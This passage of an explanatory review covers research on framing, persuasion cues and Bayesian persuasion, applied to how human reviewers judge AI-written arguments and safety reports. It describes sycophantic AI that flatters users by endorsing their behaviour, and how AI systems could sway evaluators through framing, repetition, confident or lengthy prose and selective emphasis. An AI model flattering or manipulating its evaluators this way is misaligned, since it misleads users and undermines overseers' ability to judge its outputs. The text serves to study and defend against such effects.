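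The order in which people think of reasons seems to matter too. According to query theory, people form a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why take the sure thing?" and "why gamble?". The earlier questions bring more reasons to mind, and the wording influences which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 papers. Wording shifted the order of people's thoughts (*d* = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.41). When experimenters manipulated that order, the effect of wording on choice fell from *d* = 0.92 to 0.39.

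That reduction of more than half is good evidence that the order of thoughts causes part of the effect. The exact proportion may not carry over to other settings, because these papers also covered choices between sooner and later rewards, and the starting figure of 0.92 is well above the 0.60 typical of the disease problem. Still, someone writing a long argument has a lot of control over what readers consider first. A safety report that opens with the benefits of release will probably lead readers to think of more reasons for release, even if it describes every risk later.

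Emotions may also affect how well a frame persuades. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* (Nabi et al., 2019) combined 25 studies with 5,772 participants and found that messages about gains produced more positive emotion (*d* = 0.31) and messages about losses more negative emotion (*d* = 0.22). People who felt the matching emotion were more persuaded. This might help explain why goal framing has so little effect on average, since a message about losses may do little to persuade readers if it doesn't worry them.

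### What a choice of words reveals

All these explanations treat framing as something that goes wrong in the reader's head. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still tell a listener different things, because speakers don't pick their words at random. (Whether mental shortcuts in general deserve to be called errors is a wider dispute.)

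A cup filled to half its capacity is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one. When asked for "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full than when asked for "a half-full cup". The phrase therefore carries information about the cup's past that isn't part of its literal meaning.

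Wording can imply a recommendation in the same way. In an earlier study, people acting as managers gave a research team more money if they heard that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they heard that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then gave participants a description of either an excellent team or a poor one and asked them to report its record. Participants were more likely to mention successes if the team was excellent. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team, and it makes sense to use that evidence. McKenzie and colleagues call this "information leakage".

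A 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, described by McKenzie and colleagues, suggests that such inferences can produce the whole effect. People valued a basketball player more if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than that he "missed 60%". Other participants read one of these descriptions and guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" guessed a lower percentage, which makes 40% look better. A final group saw both figures for the player, which removed the framing, along with one of these guesses about the typical player. Their ratings differed depending on which guess they saw, in much the same way as the first group's ratings had differed with the wording.

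The wording had a much smaller effect on people who knew a lot about basketball. They already knew how often players usually score, so they didn't need to guess it from the wording. But on a question about a medical treatment, the wording swayed these experts as much as it swayed everyone else. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that comparable AI systems pass 99% of the same tests is unlikely to be impressed by "passes 97%", but would probably still be swayed by wording on subjects they know less about.

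Information leakage explains attribute framing much better than it explains the disease problem. Both options in that problem use the same wording, so the word "saved" gives no obvious hint in favour of the sure option over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the account for risky choices.

Even for attributes, the inference is sound only if the speaker chooses words in the ordinary way rather than to win approval. Suppose half of all AI systems are good, and ordinary speakers quote the pass rate for 80% of the good systems and 40% of the poor ones. A reader who hears a pass rate should then put the chance that the system is good at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A speaker who only wants approval will quote the pass rate for every system, so hearing it should leave the chance at 50%. A reader who still assumes the speaker is ordinary will overrate every poor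 system the speaker presents.

Readers often can't tell whether a speaker is ordinary or wants only approval. If half of speakers are of each kind, readers will hear the pass rate for 90% of good systems and 70% of poor ones, and a reader who hears it should put the chance that the system is good at 56%. The more speakers there are who want only approval, the less weight a reader should give to flattering words. Unflattering words remain just as informative, because a speaker who wants only approval never volunteers the failure rate. A reader who hears the failure rate is therefore listening to an ordinary speaker and can lower the chance to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, the same as if all speakers were ordinary.

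It isn't clear that people make this adjustment. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cured 80% of patients or that 20% remained sick. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence the decision. Reading an argument to the contrary made no significant difference. That attitude is reasonable towards a doctor with no stake in the outcome, but not towards an AI system arguing for one side of a question, because its choice of words reveals only which side it is on.

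### Stressing one true thing over another

Emphasis framing gives a speaker more choice, because the descriptions no longer have to be equivalent. Consider an update that reduces an AI system's harmful answers from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Its developer can say that the update halves the number of harmful answers, or that it prevents one harmful answer per 10,000 answers. The relative figure sounds better, as in Fahey and colleagues' study of health authorities. The two statements are equivalent only for readers who know the starting rate. An update that cut harmful answers from 20% to 10% would also halve them, so a developer who gives only the relative figure leaves out how common harmful answers were before the update.

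The choice of baseline can also change a judgement. A self-driving car might crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober and experienced one. Both comparisons are true, and a reader who sees only one may not think to ask for the other.

A speaker can also use emphasis to shift the burden of proof. When tests are inconclusive, a company can truthfully say that nobody has shown its system to be dangerous, which makes release look like the default. A critic can just as truthfully say that nobody has shown it to be safe, which makes delay look like the default. The right default depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous system or to delay a safe one, and neither statement includes that information.

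Most of the evidence on emphasis comes from politics, where a government might present aid to the poor as a humanitarian duty or as a drain on the budget. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on several types of political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on what they did. Its effects were also small in more realistic studies, in which participants heard competing frames.

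It is hard to say how much this should reassure anyone who relies on human evaluators. A score on a rating form looks more like a stated attitude than like behaviour, and framing does affect stated attitudes. Voters also tend to have views before an experiment begins. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration and found that frames strengthened voters' existing party loyalties, whichever side the frames favoured. A reviewer who meets a new AI system for the first time may have no such loyalties, so framing could be more effective than it was in Switzerland.

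Framing can still influence people who hear opposing frames. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested combinations of frames on two issues, the control of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Opposing frames should therefore balance only if the audience finds them about equally persuasive, and the more persuasive frame may not be the one that best reflects the evidence. A critic's vivid account of a single failure could outweigh a developer's accurate report of the success rate, however often the developer repeats it.

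## Which other features of an argument are mistaken for signs that it is right?

Anchors and frames affect how an evaluator reads the facts. Other features of an argument, such as length or confidence, can persuade even an evaluator who hardly thinks about the facts. Psychologists call a surface feature like this a cue when the evaluator treats it as a sign of quality.

### Two routes to persuasion

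Around 1980, psychologists developed two similar theories of when people rely on cues. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called theirs the elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are both motivated and able to do this take the "central route" and judge the message by its arguments. Others take the "peripheral route" and judge it by cues, such as the speaker's credentials.

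In the other theory, the heuristic-systematic model, cues trigger simple rules. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gives examples such as "experts are usually right" and "people generally agree with people they like". In this model, people balance effort against reliability, so they study the arguments more closely when a mistake would matter. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that in Chaiken's theory people can use simple rules and study the arguments at the same time, while in Petty and Cacioppo's theory cues lose influence as people think harder.

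In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. All of them heard a recording that argued for a compulsory exam for final-year students. The researchers told some students that the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. The recording contained either eight strong arguments, backed by statistics, or eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers attributed the recording either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The table gives each group's average agreement, on a scale where 0 is the overall average.

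| Exam would start | Arguments | National commission | High school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised agreement by 1.1 points on average and the prestigious source raised it by 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised agreement by 0.3 points and the prestigious source raised it by 0.7.

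Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students. The finding that the source mattered more to the unaffected students barely reached statistical significance, with a test statistic of 3.92 against a threshold of about 3.91.

Larger tests have had mixed results. Simply Psychology describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, which combined 134 effects and confirmed that argument quality matters more to people who are thinking hard. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated a related experiment, which had found that argument quality mattered more to people who enjoy demanding thought. But the replication, with 2,365 students, found no sign of this pattern. Strong arguments did persuade more than weak ones, but argument quality explained only about 3% of the variation in attitudes, compared with 59% in the original.

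Petty and Cacioppo objected to details of that replication, and a team including Petty got the predicted result with a revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tried the revised procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites. The pattern appeared but was much weaker, explaining only about 2% of the variation. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Does traditional advertising theory apply to the digital world*, reproduced only three of the 27 findings from an advertising study based on the model.

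Critics also dispute what these experiments measure. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that there is only one route to persuasion. In their view, the early experiments paired long, complex arguments with short, simple cues, so people who made little effort used whatever was easiest to understand. If so, a cue that takes work to assess, such as an expert's CV several pages long, should matter most to people who are thinking hard. Other critics say the elaboration likelihood model is too flexible, because researchers can decide after seeing the results whether a feature counts as a cue, an argument or a source of bias.

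Another objection, from *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, is that these experiments mix up how well a "strong" argument supports its claim with how attractive the claim is. Students who thought hard about the exam may therefore have responded partly to the promise of better test scores rather than to the quality of the evidence for it.

People probably rely more on cues when they think less about the arguments, though perhaps not much more. A paid rater judging the three-hundredth answer of the day has little more at stake than the students who would graduate before the exam was introduced. But motivation isn't enough if the evaluator can't follow the argument. Simply Psychology gives the example of jurors who can't understand technical testimony and judge the witness by credentials or confidence instead. Distraction can also make a bad argument more persuasive,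 because it keeps listeners from thinking of objections.

### Ranking the cues

The list below ranks cues by how confident we can be that they shift judgements in a predictable direction, not by the size of the effect.

| Rank | Cue | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetition | Strong, though the effect is small |
| 2 | Specific detail | Strong for details that fit a story, weak for vivid language alone |
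| 3 | Number of people who agree | Strong for what people say in public, less clear for what they believe |
| 4 | Expressed confidence | Fairly strong, including for AI answers |
| 5 | Length | Moderate, because longer arguments often contain more reasons |
| 6 | Flattery | Moderate, with few direct tests on arguments |
| 7 | Jargon and irrelevant technical detail | Mixed, with one well-known finding that failed to replicate |
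| 8 | Ease of reading | Thin, with one related finding that failed to replicate |
| 9 | Order of presentation | Real, but the direction depends on the circumstances |

### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, who asked participants to rate statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". When participants rated another set some weeks later, they gave higher ratings to statements they had already seen than to new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

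The usual explanation for why repeated claims seem truer is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. Repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from. When experimenters taught people to associate ease with falsehood, they judged repeated claims less true than new ones. A newer explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so that they seem to fit together better. If so, repetition makes a claim more believable only when the repeated versions mean the same thing.

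*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated the effect at *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), less than half the average for anchoring. The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies in this literature reported significant results. Most of the studies were not preregistered, but those with a low risk of bias gave results similar to the rest.

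Knowledge offers little protection against repetition. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which repetition made claims more believable even to people who knew the relevant facts or were paid for accuracy, and in which the effect did not depend on cognitive ability. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect in people whose existing views opposed the repeated claim. Further repetition strengthens the effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, although the second exposure raised them the most.

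Repetition makes a claim seem truer, but the effect is smaller if people judge whether the claim is true when they first meet it. A label at that point that plainly calls the claim false can eliminate the effect, while "disputed" does little. Repetition also fails to make some extremely implausible statements more believable. A reviewer might therefore do better to assess each claim on first reading than to wait until the end of the report. Six appearances of "the safeguards held", in the summary, four chapters and the conclusion, do not amount to six pieces of evidence. Most experiments use isolated trivia, however, so the effect may be weaker in a report whose readers can see why the conclusion is repeated.

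If fluency explains the effect, then anything that makes a claim easier to process should make it seem truer. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others were in paler colours. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance and the easy ones more often. The article also notes that there is little research on this kind of fluency. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of health materials, reports that people judged rhyming proverbs more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme.

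Printing safety reports in a hard-to-read font is unlikely to make readers scrutinize them more carefully. One famous experiment suggested that people solve tricky problems better when the problems are printed in such a font, but in 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts and found no effect.

### Specific and vivid detail

Added detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1983 with a description of a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

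That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and 80% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Even if all of them were feminists, the two options would only be equally likely. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, as they did with the engineers and lawyers. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she does sound like a feminist, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller" does.

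Some readers may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by never showing anyone both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The estimates averaged 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

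How many people make this error depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Thinking about a definite number of people seems to make it easier to see that one group contains the other.

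The same multiplication applies to a long argument. Suppose a developer argues that an AI system is safe to release in five steps:

1. The tests cover the situations the system will meet in use.
2. The graders scored the tests correctly.
3. The system will behave in use as it did in the tests.
4. A monitor will detect any remaining failures.
5. Staff will respond to the monitor in time.

If each of the argument's five steps has a 0.9 probability of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For that probability to reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.98. The fourth and fifth steps lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.59, but they are likely to reassure a reader because they answer obvious worries and complete the story. Someone who agrees with every step can easily end up about 90% sure of the conclusion.

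Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes sense only if the argument needs every step. The monitor might catch failures that the tests missed, and it would then make the system safer as a second line of defence. If a system has three independent safeguards, each with a 50% chance of being enough by itself, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. A critic can also misuse the multiplication by splitting a sound argument into twenty steps and giving each a modest probability, while forgetting that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones are true. And 0.59 is only the probability that this argument works, so the system could still be safe for some other reason.

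Detail can also raise an estimate by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. In 1994, Tversky and Koehler reported that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. When others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the figures added up to 73%, which was closer to the true share of more than 90%. An arguer could therefore make a risk seem larger by listing the ways it might happen, or smaller by using a single general phrase.

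The evidence is much weaker for vividness in the ordinary sense, such as colourful language or a moving anecdote. In a 1982 review, Taylor and Thompson found little support for the common belief that vivid information persuades more than dull information. That belief rests partly on the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and one classic test of this idea showed a smaller effect when it was repeated. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. It is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 69% of their 152 participants chose the first position for most of the letters, although the third is more common. In the replication by Ebersole and colleagues, only 52% of 3,088 people did so, though a second measure, based on estimated ratios, showed a clearer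 bias.

### The number of people who agree

Chaiken suggested that people may follow a consensus rule and reject a message because others reject it. The best-known evidence for majority influence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which a group of actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. About three quarters of participants went along with the group at least once. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which 59% of 76 students did so. The students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

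These experiments measured what people said in front of others, and some participants probably knew the right answer but didn't want to stand out. A rater who works alone is under less pressure but may still treat agreement as evidence, which is often reasonable. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that telling people how many scientists agree increased belief in climate change more among those who had underestimated the agreement, as we would expect if they learnt something from the message.

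Agreement among advisers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a reader initially considers both answers equally likely. If all three agree and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. A reader who knows only that three advisers agree can't tell which case applies. Three copies of one AI system are closer to the second case, because they probably make many of the same errors.

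### Confidence and length

Confidence is a useful cue when people who know more are also more confident, and when speakers are penalized for being confidently wrong. Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that mock jurors generally believed confident witnesses more than hesitant ones, but this changed once they learned that a confident witness had made a mistake. Evaluators can make that correction only after they discover an error. A record of earlier answers might help, though it can also lead evaluators to trust the next answer more than they should.

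AI systems can express confidence freely, and it influences readers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the tool less often and answered more questions correctly. The hedging helped because participants had been relying on the tool too much.

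Length is harder to study, because a longer argument may contain better reasons. In Chaiken's first experiment, students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two. Chaiken took this as a sign that the students were studying the content, but Petty and colleagues pointed out that they could have noticed the number of arguments without thinking about any of them. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments separately. Adding weak arguments did not make the case more persuasive to students with a personal stake, but students without one were persuaded more by a larger number of arguments, almost regardless of quality.

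Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied both confidence and length in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Participants saw AI systems' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the systems' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The team then rewrote the explanations so that the confidence they expressed matched the systems' internal estimates of being right. This made participants better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

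This is stronger evidence that length can mislead than the older experiments provide, because the researchers could check the answers. It also suggests that removing confident language altogether would be a mistake, since confidence helped readers once it reflected accuracy.

### Flattery

Chaiken's experiment also comes close to testing flattery. Students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature. The administrator then argued for an unrelated proposal, that people should sleep less or that the university should change its terms. The administrator who praised undergraduates persuaded students more than the one who insulted them, but only when the students didn't expect to discuss the proposal. Because the experiment compared praise with insults, it can't show whether praise persuades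 more than a neutral remark. The administrator also praised undergraduates in general, not any particular reader.

AI systems can flatter individuals by endorsing their behaviour. In a 2025 paper on sycophantic AI (AI that tells users what they want to hear), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed real conflicts from their own lives. Participants rated responses that endorsed their behaviour as higher in quality than responses that didn't, and the endorsements also made them more convinced that they had been in the right. Endorsement is a particularly awkward cue for a rater because the flattering part of the response is also the answer to the user's question, which is the part that needs checking.

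### Jargon and irrelevant technical detail

Technical language can suggest expertise and make an argument too hard to check. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave 81 people with no training in neuroscience good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations mentioned the brain in a way that added nothing to the reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3, this raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but barely changed the rating of good ones, which went from 0.86 to 0.90. In terms of the both-sides test, the extra detail helped only the false side, which made the two sides harder to tell apart. It did not mislead experts in neuroscience.

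Other studies have also found that neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, but jargon may not be the cause. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found in 2015 that a plain reference to the brain had as much effect as technical terms. They also found that longer explanations were more satisfying, independently of the effect of neuroscience. In 2013, Michael and colleagues tested the related claim that pictures of brains make a scientific argument more convincing. They found little or no effect in almost 2,000 people.

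Jargon can also backfire. In experiments by Oppenheimer, readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. A persuader is therefore probably safer adding a relevant-sounding technical fact to an otherwise readable argument than relying on complicated prose to impress people.

### Order of presentation

People sometimes favour the side they hear first and sometimes the side they hear last. In 1959, Miller and Campbell tested both possibilities with edited transcripts of a trial. The first side had an advantage when participants encountered the two sides back to back and gave their verdict a week later. The second side had an advantage when a week separated the two sides and participants gave their verdict immediately after the second, probably because they had forgotten much of the first case.

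The order of evidence can affect a reader's conclusion even if the reader forgets nothing. In a model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, people update their belief after each piece of evidence, and evidence moves the belief more when the belief is further from the end of the scale that the evidence supports. Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a favourable report closes 60% of the distance to 1, and an unfavourable report closes 60% of the distance to 0. If the favourable report comes first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If it comes second, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. In both cases, the reader ends up on the side of the midpoint that the later report supports.

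An arguer who controls both the timing and the order might be able to exploit this, but one who controls only the order can't be sure which position is better. Organisers can randomly choose which of two AI answers appears first, so that over many comparisons neither gains an advantage from its position. Any single verdict could still depend on the order.

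## Are these shortcuts mistakes, or sound rules that a dishonest speaker can abuse?

Trusting a detailed answer over a vague one is often sensible, because people who know a subject can usually supply details. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether such shortcuts count as errors. Training evaluators to avoid these shortcuts should help if they are flaws, but if they are sound rules, it could make evaluators worse at judging honest speakers.

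### Gigerenzer against Kahneman and Tversky

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known critic of the research programme that Tversky and Kahneman began. Gigerenzer (1991) credited them with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic in psychology but rejected many of their conclusions. Kahneman and Tversky answered him in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and he replied in the same issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996).

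One of Gigerenzer's complaints is that Kahneman and Tversky define correct reasoning too narrowly. They say it is a mistake to think that Linda, a woman described in their experiment, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts. Gigerenzer answers that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so its rules may not apply to a question about one woman. He adds that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that "and" is ambiguous too. In studies he cites, 20 to 50% of participants took "bank teller" to imply that Linda was not a feminist, and 10 to 20% read the other option as "if Linda is a bank teller, she is a feminist", which can easily be more probable.

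Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that people readily follow the rule in simple cases, such as when asked whether someone is more likely to die within a week or within a year. Gigerenzer replies that context matters even there. If a patient is close to death, a sensible person might answer "within a week", taking the question to mean this week or the rest of the year.

His other complaint is that the heuristics are too vague to test, because they can explain opposite results and so predict neither. When people ignored the numbers of engineers and lawyers, researchers attributed this to judging by resemblance. If people had relied on those numbers too heavily, researchers could have called it anchoring.

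The two sides also disagreed about questions that use counts instead of probabilities. Gigerenzer reports that counts cut the share of participants who made the error in the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less, and roughly tripled the share of answers that agreed with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Kahneman and Tversky objected that judgements of frequency also show large biases. Gigerenzer agreed, said he had never claimed otherwise, and wanted models that predict when people will go wrong. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* finds his position less extreme than Kahneman and Tversky had suggested, since he accepts that questions about single cases can have right answers and objects only to researchers assuming what those answers are.

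But ambiguous wording can't explain everything, because the forecasters asked about Poland made a similar error even though none of them saw both options. Gigerenzer answers that no participant in this kind of experiment contradicts themselves, which is true but doesn't help an evaluator much. A persuader shows each reader one version and benefits if the more detailed version is more convincing, whether or not any reader has been inconsistent.

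Gigerenzer's approach is more useful for predicting when a shortcut will fail. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* argues that researchers should study people's thinking under conditions typical of everyday life. A rule that fails on a puzzle may work well in the environment where people normally use it. It may also stop working when that environment changes, and a persuader can sometimes cause the change.

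### Are people hard to fool?

Some psychologists think listeners are better defended than the catalogue of biases suggests. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Listeners benefit from communication only if enough of what they accept is true, and speakers benefit only if people listen. If listeners were easily fooled, they would do better to ignore speakers. People communicate a great deal, which suggests that they trust each other about the right amount, at least on average. The paper compares this to walking through a crowd, where people feel safe partly because everyone is watching for collisions.

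In their account, people check both the speaker and the message. Understanding a message already involves recalling related beliefs, so listeners can notice a contradiction with little extra effort. These habits start early. Sixteen-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before.

An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read and need effort to reject it. Participants read statements about the meanings of foreign words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". If something distracted them while they read "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment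 in 2005 with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they found no automatic belief.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) also supports the case for vigilance. It combined data from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12). They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (*d* = 0.32), so they tended to err towards scepticism.

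People do much worse at detecting lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, which found that people without special training were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they believed the other 53% of lies. If half of all statements are true, a statement that such a listener believes has only about a 54% chance of being true (0.61/(0.61 + 0.53)). Sperber and colleagues accept that even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, including when the liar is three years old.

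The two sets of results may differ because readers can compare a news story with what they know about the world, while participants in a typical lie-detection study have little to go on except the speaker's manner. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that these behavioural cues are mostly uninformative, but that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a message is informative. He was responding to *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, which suggested that distrust can make people less accurate by leading them to rely on false signs of lying. Levine finds this implausible because a useless cue should produce random errors, not consistently wrong answers.

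Suspicion can also improve people's reasoning. In an experiment by Copeland and colleagues, described in *Beware of vested interests*, participants judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. They were better at rejecting invalid conclusions from a corrupt politician than from a respected member of the community. The source did not significantly affect their accuracy on valid conclusions.

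People are hardest to fool when they know something about the subject or have a reason to distrust the speaker. A reviewer reading an AI system's argument in an unfamiliar field may have neither advantage. The evolutionary argument implies only that trust has been useful on average among people, who often meet again and have reputations to protect. A listener who does well on average can still be badly misled by an unusual kind of speaker.

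### A cue is only as good as its link with truth

How much an evaluator should trust a cue depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right, after seeing the cue, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose 60% of right answers and 15% of wrong answers come in fluent, detailed and technically assured prose. Such prose is then four times as common among right answers, so an evaluator who starts at 50% confidence that an answer is right should move to 80% after seeing it. If the prose becomes equally common in right and wrong answers, the evaluator should stay at 50%. An evaluator who keeps using the old rule will be 80% confident but right only half the time.

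Fluent technical prose used to be evidence of knowledge partly because it was harder to produce without it. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, education can reveal ability because it is easier for able people to obtain. A signal that was equally hard for everyone to obtain would not separate the able from the rest. An engineer might once have written five convincing pages about corrosion in an afternoon, while someone bluffing would have needed weeks. A language model can now write those pages for either person in a minute.

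This argument assumes that the cue was informative to begin with. It probably was, though less than people might think, because skilled advocates have always been able to write well in support of false claims. The ratio of 4 is only an illustration.

It also assumes that language models make the cue equally easy for both sides to produce. That is truer of style than of detail. A model can invent a reference instantly, but a reader who looks for it won't find it. If a quarter of the details in a false argument are themselves false, a reader who checks five at random has a 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, chance of finding at least one. Details that survive checking are therefore still some evidence for an argument, even if a page of unchecked details isn't. Style may also help a reader distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and the strong model will be right more often. But if a model writes equally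 well whether it is right or wrong, a reader can't use its style to tell which of its answers to believe.

Polished prose can lose most of its value as a cue before everyone uses a language model. Suppose models write half of all answers, always in polished prose, and are right half the time, while people write the rest as before. Then 80% of right answers and 57.5% of wrong ones are polished, so polished prose should raise an evaluator's confidence in an answer from 50% to only 58%.

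Readers who notice this change can protect themselves by giving the cue less weight. Participants studied by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had not fully done so, since they put more trust in longer AI explanations. When readers do adjust, honest experts lose an easy way to show that they know their subject. Readers could also overcorrect. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites Pfänder and Altay's finding as a sign that people online may already reject true information more readily than they accept falsehoods.

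### Persuading a judge who has no biases

Even an evaluator who weighed every cue correctly could be led to a verdict that suits the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full results honestly.

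With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With an investigation that reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt in 3/7 of cases when the defendant is innocent. In 100 typical cases, this gives:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
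|---|---|---|---|
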